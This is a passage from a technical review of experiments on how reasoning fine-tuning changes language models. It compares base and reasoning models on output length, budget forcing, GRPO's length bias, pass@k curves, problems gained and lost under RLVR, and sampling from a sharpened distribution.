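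Ward, Riechers and Shai trained adapters of this kind in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025). According to Venhoff and colleagues, these adapters recover 73–90% of reasoning performance. The meaning of that range depends on whether it is a share of the final score or of the improvement from training. If training raised a model's score from 60% to 90%, an adapter that reached 80% of the final score would score 72%, recovering only 40% of the improvement.

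Adding the trained category vectors is an even smaller change, since it involves 5 to 15 vectors at one layer and leaves every weight unchanged, though the hybrid also needs the reasoning model to determine when to apply them. The training data can also be tiny. Venhoff and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who markedly improved reasoning with reinforcement learning on a single well-chosen example. A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, so most of that improvement must come from abilities it already had.

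A small change to the weights can still have large effects on activations. A vector added at one layer affects the layers above it, and one different word can change the rest of a trace. These experiments limit how much new machinery fine-tuning has to build, but they don't establish how different the resulting activations will be.

### Reorganisation or better timing

Harrasse and colleagues describe a global reorganisation of a model's internal activity, while Venhoff and colleagues describe better timing of existing behaviours. Both can be true. When a hybrid starts to check its work, it writes a different trace, so its later activations differ too, even though no weight has changed. "Global reorganisation" could also mean that training rebuilt the mechanisms that produce the trace, but the interventions give little reason to believe this stronger claim for models trained only by reinforcement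 learning.

But none of the four pairs behind the claim about latent policy states is of that kind. They are QwQ-32B and the first three distilled pairs in the table of hybrids, and for these steering recovers between none and a fifth of the gap. The idea that fine-tuning only teaches timing is therefore weakest for the models that Harrasse and colleagues studied. The Llama pair offers the best evidence of a deeper change. Its base model has the signal that precedes backtracking, but the signal doesn't make it backtrack, and the trained vectors don't improve its accuracy either. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the network responds to its own activations. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning distorts the arrangement of activations more than RLVR does.

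None of this shows that the fitted states are the part that changed. Policy transplantation was meant to show this, and the hybrids make its results more surprising. For the same two pairs of models, the hybrids used trained vectors and could consult a reasoning model at every token, yet their accuracy on GSM8K was slightly below the base model's. To produce its reported results, transplantation would have to do much better with a push every 20 tokens, usually towards the state the model is already in. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because steering can help on some problems and hurt on others. But the most likely reason for the difference is that the hybrids were tested on all kinds of problems, and transplantation only on those the base model had just failed.

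The ORZ pairs would allow a more direct comparison of the two ideas. An analyst could fit the switching model to traces from a base model, its hybrid and the corresponding reasoning model, using the same number of sentences and states for each. The hybrid has the base model's weights, so if its persistence and transitions resembled the reasoning model's, a few well-timed interventions would be enough to produce the "richer" organisation. If they stayed close to the base model's while the hybrid's accuracy rose, the states would have little to do with the improvement.

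## Experiments that control the length of the output

Reasoning models write longer answers than their base models, and the extra length alone might explain their higher scores. Researchers have tested this by cutting reasoning traces short, forcing them to continue, skipping them, and training models to keep them brief. In mathematics, much of the gain seems to remain when the lengths are equal, although the best evidence comes from a single pair of models. For knowledge questions, none of these experiments compares a base model with its reasoning version at the same length.

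### How much longer the answers are

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) compares the base version of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a reasoning version produced by RLVR alone. On MATH-500, with a limit of 31,744 tokens per answer, the base model scored 41.7% and averaged 4,625 tokens per answer, while the reasoning model scored 75.1% and averaged 9,408.

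The averages understate the difference in length because about 12% of the base model's answers hit the limit, and these account for roughly 82% of its tokens. For the reasoning model, 19% of answers hit the limit. Answers that finished before the limit averaged roughly 900 tokens for the base model and 4,200 for the reasoning model, so a typical reasoning trace is four or five times as long.

Early reinforcement learning may not lengthen answers to easy problems much. *R²PO* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained for 100 steps, using 100 problems from GSM8K. Correct answers averaged 212 tokens in both, and wrong ones grew only from 281 to 295.

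### Why more tokens can help

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each token passes through every layer once, so the model computes a single-token answer in 32 sequential steps. If it first writes 100 tokens of working, each token becomes input for the next, and the chain of dependent steps grows to more than 3,000.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that, for certain questions about whether two points in a network are connected, it can take exponentially many short reasoning traces to match one long one. As a rough illustration, suppose a short trace runs out of tokens with ten two-way forks in the path still unexplored. If the model has to guess at each fork, it will get all ten right about once in 1,000 tries.

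*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result on tasks with many dependent steps. Gemma3 12B answered repeatedly without a reasoning trace until its answers totaled as many tokens as one trace. Taking a majority vote among these answers helped slightly, but using a reasoning trace helped much more.

A longer output also gives a model room to catch mistakes. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model counted two r's in "raspberry" and began to end its output. A program blocked the ending and added the word "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and found three.

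Gekhman and colleagues found that even meaningless filler can help with factual recall. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, rows of dots did not improve probe accuracy.

To measure how length affects accuracy, an experiment has to set the length of the traces, because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports accuracy above 80% for traces under 256 tokens and below 30% for traces over 1,024, but the model determined those lengths, so we can't conclude that shorter traces would have been better.

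### Cutting and extending traces

Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model, on 1,000 reasoning traces written by a Gemini model. They then controlled the length of its traces with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten a trace, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has produced so far. To lengthen one, the program blocks that marker and appends "Wait".

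| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| After fine-tuning, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

With budget forcing, the model solved two more problems on AIME, two more on MATH-500 and six more on GPQA Diamond, gains too small to be sure of. On AIME, accuracy levelled off by the sixth forced extension, and blocking the ending too often sent the model into loops. Fine-tuning made a much bigger difference, but it also taught the model to write long traces, so the first two rows do not compare outputs of equal length. A separate test partly makes up for this, because even a vote among 64 answers from the chat model scored below the fine-tuned model. Extra tokens alone therefore probably don't explain the gain, at least when the model uses them for independent attempts.

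*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) grades the same outputs from six reasoning models, including Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3.6-Plus, under limits of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Accuracy dropped substantially at tight limits, and models with concise traces tended to lose less. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) makes models stop reasoning and answer after a set limit, from 0 to 28,000 tokens. The best limit varied with the model and the task, and OpenReason-7B did best on average with no trace at all.

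Cutting off a model's output is not a fair test of what the model could do in few tokens. A model that normally writes 8,000 tokens may spend the first 2,000 exploring, so a cut at that point would leave it without an answer. The drop in accuracy shows that the model's usual method needs length, but not that length is the source of its advantage over the base model.

### Skipping the trace or training for a short one

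*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tests NoThinking, a method that fills in the thinking section for the model. The inserted text, as quoted in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025), is "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then goes straight to its solution, where it can still work through the problem step by step.

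At low token budgets, NoThinking usually had higher accuracy on a single attempt, but the ordinary mode did better at around 3,500 tokens. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the ordinary mode was ahead even at low budgets. In theorem proving, NoThinking matched the ordinary mode with less than a third of the tokens. Both modes use the same weights, so a reasoning model evidently keeps much of its ability without the long trace. Comparing the two modes can't show how much of that ability the base model would have at the same length.

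Developers can also train a model to be brief, for example by giving it a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens. *L1* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to control how long a model reasons. Its 1,024-token version produced about as much text per problem as a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion parameters and no reasoning training. But the L1 model gained significantly from a majority vote over several answers, while the Qwen model hardly gained at all, so the two must differ in more than length. Perhaps the L1 model reaches the right answer more consistently than any particular wrong one.

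In their own RLVR runs, Wang and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens and gave no reward to any that reached the limit without a final answer. Qwen3-14B still improved from 72% to 87% on MATH-500. They allowed longer answers in the test, but training could not reward the model for writing more than 4,096 tokens.

### Base models made to write more

The same team also lengthened the base model's answers without changing its weights, by fixing the first few characters of each answer and letting the model continue. The results below are for the base model Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500.

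| Fixed opening | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 4,779 |
| Full stop, new line | 26.2 | 3,528 |
| Full stop, new line, "Okay" | 70.6 | 8,519 |
| "Okay" | 74.9 | 7,297 |
| Full stop, blank line | 76.6 | 6,488 |
| Full stop, blank line, "Okay" | 76.9 | 6,700 |

The best openings make answers longer, but the longest answers in the table are not the most accurate. Some other openings led to about twice as many tokens as the best one and did worse than no fixed opening. When the team graded each answer only up to a token limit, the best opening did better than no fixed opening at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

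In an even clearer test, one of the two versions of Olmo-3-7B writes the opening, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and the other writes the rest.

| Opening by | Rest by | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 | 4,625 |
| Base model | Reasoning model | 43.7 | 8,380 |
| Reasoning model | Reasoning model | 75.1 | 9,408 |
| Reasoning model | Base model | 77.7 | 6,831 |

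When the reasoning model continues from the base model's opening, it writes almost twice as much as the base model would but is hardly more accurate. When the base model continues from the reasoning model's opening, it writes less than the reasoning model does and is at least as accurate. Length therefore explains little of the 33-point gain. Nearly all of the gain depends on how the answer begins, so little of it reflects new skill in continuing a solution.

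Olmo-3-7B may be unusually easy to prompt in this way. Its later training data contains synthetic reasoning traces, 83% of which open with "Okay", so the base model had already learned what tends to follow that word. Llama-3.1-8B, the base model in one of the pairs that Harrasse and colleagues study, hasn't learned to make use of longer output. After four worked examples, opening with "Okay" raised its average output length from 2,880 to 4,718 tokens but lowered its accuracy from 18.7% to 15.3%.

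Olmo-3-7B with a fixed opening keeps the base model's weights, as the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues do, so its traces could also be used to test whether the latent policy states depend on new weights.

### Longer answers as a side effect of training

R1-Zero's traces grew during reinforcement learning, and it is natural to take this as a sign of deeper reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that some of the growth may come from the training objective. R1-Zero's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Without the cap on updates and the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy, its objective is

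$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,$$

where $G$ is the number of answers to a question, $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. Training pushes $J$ up. Because of the division by $|o_i|$, each token in an answer counts in proportion to $A_i/|o_i|$.

If two wrong answers to the same question have 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and each has an advantage of −0.6, each token has a weight of −0.0006 in the short answer and −0.00006 in the long one. The update therefore pushes down each token of the long answer only a tenth as hard. Over many updates, this favours long wrong answers over short wrong ones. Among correct answers, it favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more of the credit. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026)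 explains, the bias therefore lengthens answers when a model is mostly wrong and shortens them when it is mostly right.

The corrected objective that Wang and colleagues use divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, $N$, instead of by the length of each answer:

$$J' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward for answers to the same question. Every token in the two wrong answers now has the same weight. The advantage is also no longer divided by the standard deviation.

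The bias is real, but its size is uncertain. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong answers leads to longer outputs than training on right answers alone, as expected. The software behind SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero also divides by answer length, though it uses a different algorithm. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* calls the effect in GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers roughly balance within an update.

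Correcting the objective doesn't remove the accuracy gains. Qwen3-14B's 15-point improvement came from a run with the corrected objective, and *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) finds the same performance trends with and without the correction. Some of the length of R1's traces may therefore be a by-product that doesn't improve accuracy, and if so, the models distilled from R1 have learned to copy it.

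### One long trace or ten short answers

A budget of 8,000 tokens allows either one long trace or a majority vote over ten answers of 800 tokens each. The vote's accuracy depends on how often a short answer is right and on whether the wrong answers agree. The table gives the chance that the vote picks the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

| Chance that one short answer is right | All wrong answers the same | All wrong answers different |
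|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 12% |
| 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 40% | 27% | 96% |
| 60% | 73% | Almost 100% |

If an 800-token answer is right 40% of the time and the mistakes are scattered over different wrong answers, one long trace can hardly do better than a vote among several such answers. If 800 tokens are rarely enough and a short answer is right only 5% of the time, a long trace that is right 13% of the time does better than the vote.

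Experiments with equal budgets mostly favour sequential reasoning. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three benchmarks, and chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent chains in 95.6% of configurations. In *L1*, a longer trace was almost always better than a vote among shorter ones. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports the opposite result with 16,000 tokens, where full parallel traces were about 22% more accurate than a single trace prolonged by prompts to think more. Because the single trace was extended artificially, this result is mainly evidence against forcing a model to continue after it has finished.

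Voting can also improve when it favours shorter traces. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) divides each answer's vote count by the logarithm of the average length of the traces that reach it. This method beat ordinary voting on AIME for samples from QwQ, R1 and another reasoning model. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also beats standard voting by using only the traces that finish first. Within a single reasoning model, then, the longest traces are often not the most useful.

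The results for Olmo-3-7B come closest to a fair comparison between a base model and its own reasoning version. Two answers from the base model use about 9,250 tokens, almost the same as one from the reasoning model. Voting between two answers is barely better than taking a single answer, because a vote can't settle a disagreement between them. At equal average token use, the base model therefore scores a little over 40% on MATH-500 and the reasoning model 75%, so nearly all of the gain remains.

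The base model catches up when it uses more tokens. A vote among nine of its answers is as accurate as one answer with the best fixed opening, and slightly more accurate than one answer from the reasoning model. Those nine answers use about 42,000 tokens, more than four times the reasoning model's average, but most of those tokens come from answers that never stop. Nine base-model answers of normal length would use only about 8,000 tokens, so stopping runaway answers early could greatly reduce the total. Early stopping would also save tokens for the reasoning model, and the gap at equal token use could then be much smaller than 33 points.

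This comparison covers one pair of models and one test. No experiment here compares base and reasoning models at matched answer lengths for any of the four model pairs used to support the claim about latent policy states, or for distilled models on AIME, where reasoning models make some of their largest gains.

### Knowledge questions

On multiple-choice questions, switching reasoning on can matter more than allowing a longer trace. *ReasonLab* (2026) finds that switching it on adds 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4, while raising the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens adds only 0.5 to 2.1 points across four model families. But at one of the larger settings, the models used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question. Most of the extra budget went unused, so we can't infer from these small gains what a much longer trace would do.

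*Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) finds a stronger effect on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. The model scored 68.9% with its thinking mode off. With thinking on, it scored 61.6% at a limit of 1,024 tokens, 72.3% at 4,000 and 76.0% at 16,000. The model did worse with the 1,024-token limit than with no thinking, which again suggests that cutting a trace short disrupts its usual method. Many MMMU questions require working something out from a diagram, so the gain from longer traces may have little to do with knowledge.

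Both studies vary the length of the output while keeping the weights fixed, and neither includes a base model. They therefore can't show how much of a reasoning model's gain on MMLU-Pro would remain if the base model wrote equally long answers. The tests by Yao and colleagues showed that there is often no gain on plain factual recall.

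## Experiments that draw many samples

A base model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts is able to solve it, but will nearly always fail a test that allows only one attempt. If reasoning fine-tuning only makes good solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. Base models often do catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but they don't catch up with distilled models in the same way.

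### How pass@k depends on k

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $n$ answers to a problem, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. The estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 0.53. The score on a test is the average of these estimates over its problems.

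Suppose a test has two problems. The tuned model always solves the first and never solves the second, while the base model solves each 10% of the time.

| | k = 1 | k = 7 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The tuned model is far better for a user who wants one answer. The base model can solve more problems when given 32 attempts at each, but that only helps a user who can recognise the right answer among them.

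When $k = n$, the estimate for a problem is 1 if any answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the high-$k$ end of a pass@k curve can depend on a single trace that reached the correct answer by luck.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem from base models and their RLVR versions. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The RLVR models did better with one answer per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models passed them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. Two RLVR models that led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at $k = 1$ also fell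 behind as $k$ grew.

The team saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it at several points during training to see when the losses occur. The table gives percentage scores on MATH-500 and on 821 problems from Omni-MATH, a harder set of olympiad problems.

| Training updates | Omni-MATH, k = 1 | Omni-MATH, k = 256 | MATH-500, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 256 |
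|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the first 150 updates produced 14.9 of the 18.1 points gained at $k = 1$ but only 0.8 of the 5.2 points lost at $k = 256$, so stopping there would have kept most of the gain and avoided most of the loss.

Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently win at large $k$ on all benchmarks is too strong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different reinforcement learning algorithms, and all six models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at $k = 256$. The leads are at most 1.2 points, or six problems, so it is fairer to call this a tie.

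Formatting errors probably make the base models' curves steeper. The team gave these models no worked examples, and their answers were often badly formatted. A model that usually puts a correct answer in the wrong place will score poorly at $k = 1$ and well at $k = 256$.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RLVR version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RLVR model's traces, although this test covered only two problems. Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it stayed below the base model's, so less random sampling does not fully explain the narrower range of solved problems.

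### Problems gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares models problem by problem, because an average can hide losses behind gains. It counts a problem as solved if at least one answer is correct, and most of its comparisons use between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per problem. One of its main examples is ProRL-1.5B-v2, which researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere trained with RLVR for an unusually long time. That model started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the comparison shows what reinforcement learning adds to a distilled model.

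| Problems | Solved by both | Only by ProRL | Only by the starting model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL gained 48 problems and lost 175. If the two models had the same success rates, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so a difference this large is not sampling noise. But the starting model could solve many more problems than it couldn't, so ProRL had more chances to lose problems than to gain them. ProRL lost 6.8% of the problems the starting model could solve and gained 5.7% of those it couldn't, so the two rates are much closer than the counts.

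Losses outnumber gains in all eight RLVR models in the study. The difference is negligible in some, such as a 14B Phi-4 model with 23 losses and 16 gains.

The team also used Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can check automatically. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of puzzles in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% in one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other types of puzzle, including a larger graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. Reinforcement learning can therefore make new problems solvable in a practical number of attempts, at least for a model that starts from distillation.

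### Why reinforcement can lose solutions

Nothing in the reward itself requires a model to lose solutions. Suppose training maximises the average reward $r$ minus a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving away from the base model's probabilities $p$. The ideal result for any one problem is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}}.$$

Every correct trace becomes more probable by the same factor. If $e^{1/\lambda} = 100$, a 1% solve rate in the base model rises to 50% in the tuned model. Pass@k would rise for every $k$, and the model would keep the same variety of correct solutions.

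Real training falls short of this because the model learns from a limited number of samples. With 16 answers per question, a problem with a 1% success rate yields no correct answer 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from it. Frequent solutions also get most of the reinforcement. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update scales with the probability of the answer it reinforces. If a model uses one correct method 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, the common method gets about ten times as much reinforcement.

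Training on one problem can also hurt another, because all problems share the same weights. After a small update on answer $y$ to problem $x$, the change in the log-probability of answer $y'$ to problem $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. The dot product measures whether the same change in the weights would make both answers more probable. If it is negative, reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the other answer less likely, even if that answer is also correct.

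Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect on correct answers that the base model had written and found that it grew worse as training continued. Averaged over four mathematics tests, pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 updates. Checkpoints with more of this interference also tended to have larger drops in pass@128. This correlation fits the explanation but does not prove it, because interference and the drop could both grow during training even if some other effect of training caused the drop.

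Their best example involves the two ways in which Qwen2.5-Math models solve problems, in ordinary language and in code. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, and training gradually eliminated code. But code had worked better on Minerva, so the model lost an advantage there. (Under the random rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, the same family of models moved towards code, so the direction depends on the training.)

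*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a related failure: training converges on a wrong approach after too few samples. It concludes that concentrating probability helps on easy problems, but that problems at the edge of a model's ability require continued variety.

### Lucky guesses

The main objection to pass@k at large $k$ is that a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of 64% and a pass@8192 above 99.9%. Wrong answers in real traces tend to cluster around plausible mistakes, so bad reasoning probably inflates models' scores much less than this.

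Lucky guesses are likely to raise the base model's pass@k more than the fine-tuned model's, because a model that tries more different answers will hit the right one by accident more often. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of the final answers across 32 attempts at each problem and found 1.30 for ProRL's starting model and 0.66 for ProRL. They acknowledge that their tests may accept a correct final answer without checking the reasoning, citing Wen and colleagues (2025) on the problem. A stricter version of pass@k would count an answer only if the reasoning is also correct.

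Yue and colleagues did a small check of this kind by hand. They read every trace that ended in the right answer on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes guess without writing any reasoning.

| Test | Model | Hard problems solved | With at least one sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Base | 25 | 24 |
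| GSM8K | RLVR | 25 | 23 |
| AIME 2024 | Base | 7 | 5, with one unclear |
| AIME 2024 | RLVR | 6 | 4 |

The base model's rare successes were about as sound as the RLVR model's. The AIME sample is tiny, but the curves also cross on programming tasks, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Lucky guesses therefore probably don't explain why base models catch up at $k$ in the tens or hundreds.

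They are a bigger problem for the comparisons with thousands of attempts. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report a pass@8192 of 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for an earlier version of ProRL. The difference is three problems, and a correct answer that appears once in 8,192 attempts is weak evidence of ability.

### Longer training, different training and distillation

The ProRL paper offers another reply, attributing the narrowing partly to training that is too short and partly to tests in subjects that the base model had already learned thoroughly. The three puzzle types on which ProRL keeps its lead support this explanation. But ProRL lost more problems than it gained, and longer training with an ordinary recipe makes the narrowing worse. When Wu and colleagues trained a distilled 1.5B model for 300 steps, its pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, it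 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% during training, then fell to 66.7% by the end.

Changing which problems the model trains on seems more promising. SELF, a method by Nguyen and colleagues, trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong. It also replaces the usual penalty with one that discourages the model from dropping any of the base model's solutions. The table gives pass@1024 for AIME and pass@256 for Minerva, in percent.

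| Starting model | Test | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 75.9 | 67.8 | 80.9 |
| | AIME 2025 | 67.8 | 64.1 | 69.5 |
| | Minerva | 70.7 | 65.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 89.6 |
| | AIME 2025 | 67.6 | 58.6 | 72.0 |
| | Minerva | 66.9 | 60.7 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 51.7 |
| | AIME 2025 | 48.2 | 25.3 | 51.8 |
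| | Minerva | 49.3 | 50.7 | 57.4 |

SELF beats GRPO in all nine rows and the starting model in seven, with similar accuracy on a single attempt. Lucky guesses may inflate the AIME values, but the Minerva results show the same pattern. Narrowing therefore seems to result from common training recipes rather than a fixed limit of RLVR. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that the right sequence of training problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

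Distillation is more reliable than RLVR at widening the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, across the whole pass@k curve. But the distilled model differed from the RLVR models in its training data as well as its training method. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both methods on the same dataset.

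| Test, pass@256 | Base model | Supervised training | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 |
| AMC 2023 (an easier contest) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 |
| MATH-500 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Minerva | 63.2 | 66.9 | 55.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2 | 81.8 | 72.9 |

On a single attempt at Minerva problems, the RLVR model scored 40.8% and the supervised model 36.0%. The supervised model had more information to learn from, because a worked solution contains far more than a verdict of right or wrong. Distillation relies partly on this extra information, so the idea that fine-tuning only concentrates existing solutions is least plausible for the three distilled pairs of Harrasse and colleagues.

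### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

If RLVR mainly makes already probable solutions more probable, a change in sampling might have the same effect without training. One way is to raise the probability of each whole trace $x$ to a power and rescale:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}.$$

If a model can write only two traces, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then $\alpha = 4$ changes these to 0.84 and 0.16.

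A temperature of 1/4 applies the same power to one token at a time, which can have the opposite effect. Suppose opening A leads to one trace with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three traces with probability 0.2 each. Low temperature applies the power to the openings' probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives B a probability of 84%. Sharpening whole traces gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $3 \times 0.2^4$, so A has a probability of 84%. Sharpening whole traces therefore favours openings that lead to one very probable solution over openings that lead to many less probable ones.

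No program can add up the probabilities of all possible traces, so Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, approximate the sharpened distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the base model at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and write a new version of everything after it.
3. Replace the current text $x$ with the new version $x'$ with probability

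$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x' \mid x)}\right),$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

The program uses only the base model's probabilities and never checks an answer. The results below are percentages for single answers, with $\alpha = 4$.

| Base model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened traces | RLVR |
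|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |

On MATH-500, sharpening recovered about 87% of the RLVR gain for both models. Low temperature alone recovered 67% and 54%, without extra compute. Sharpening also kept more variety than RLVR. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, sharpening had a higher pass@k than the RLVR model for every $k$ above 1 and matched the base model at the largest $k$.

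However, these RLVR models are not typical reasoning models. The one built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 671 tokens per answer on MATH-500, hardly more than the base model's 600. Karan and Du also report a very large advantage over RLVR in programming for a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. But the RLVR version of that model scored 13.4%, below the untuned model's 21.3%, so it is a poor comparison.

The method multiplies the number of generated tokens by roughly $N T / 4B$, where $N$ is the number of rewrites per block, $T$ the length of the trace and $B$ the length of a block. For the paper's average trace of 679 tokens, it generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With the same blocks, the multiple would be over 100 for a trace of 8,192 tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution without repeated rewriting, runs 7 to 40 times faster than this method, and does at least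 as well in 13 of 16 comparisons.

Sharpening helped much less in an experiment with longer answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and used Karan and Du's sampler with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, ordinary sampling scored 71.1%, sharpening 73.5% and the RLVR model 84.4%, so sharpening recovered only 18% of the RLVR model's gain. Part of the contrast comes from the baseline, because ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6. On AIME, sharpening gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling or over always taking the most probable token.

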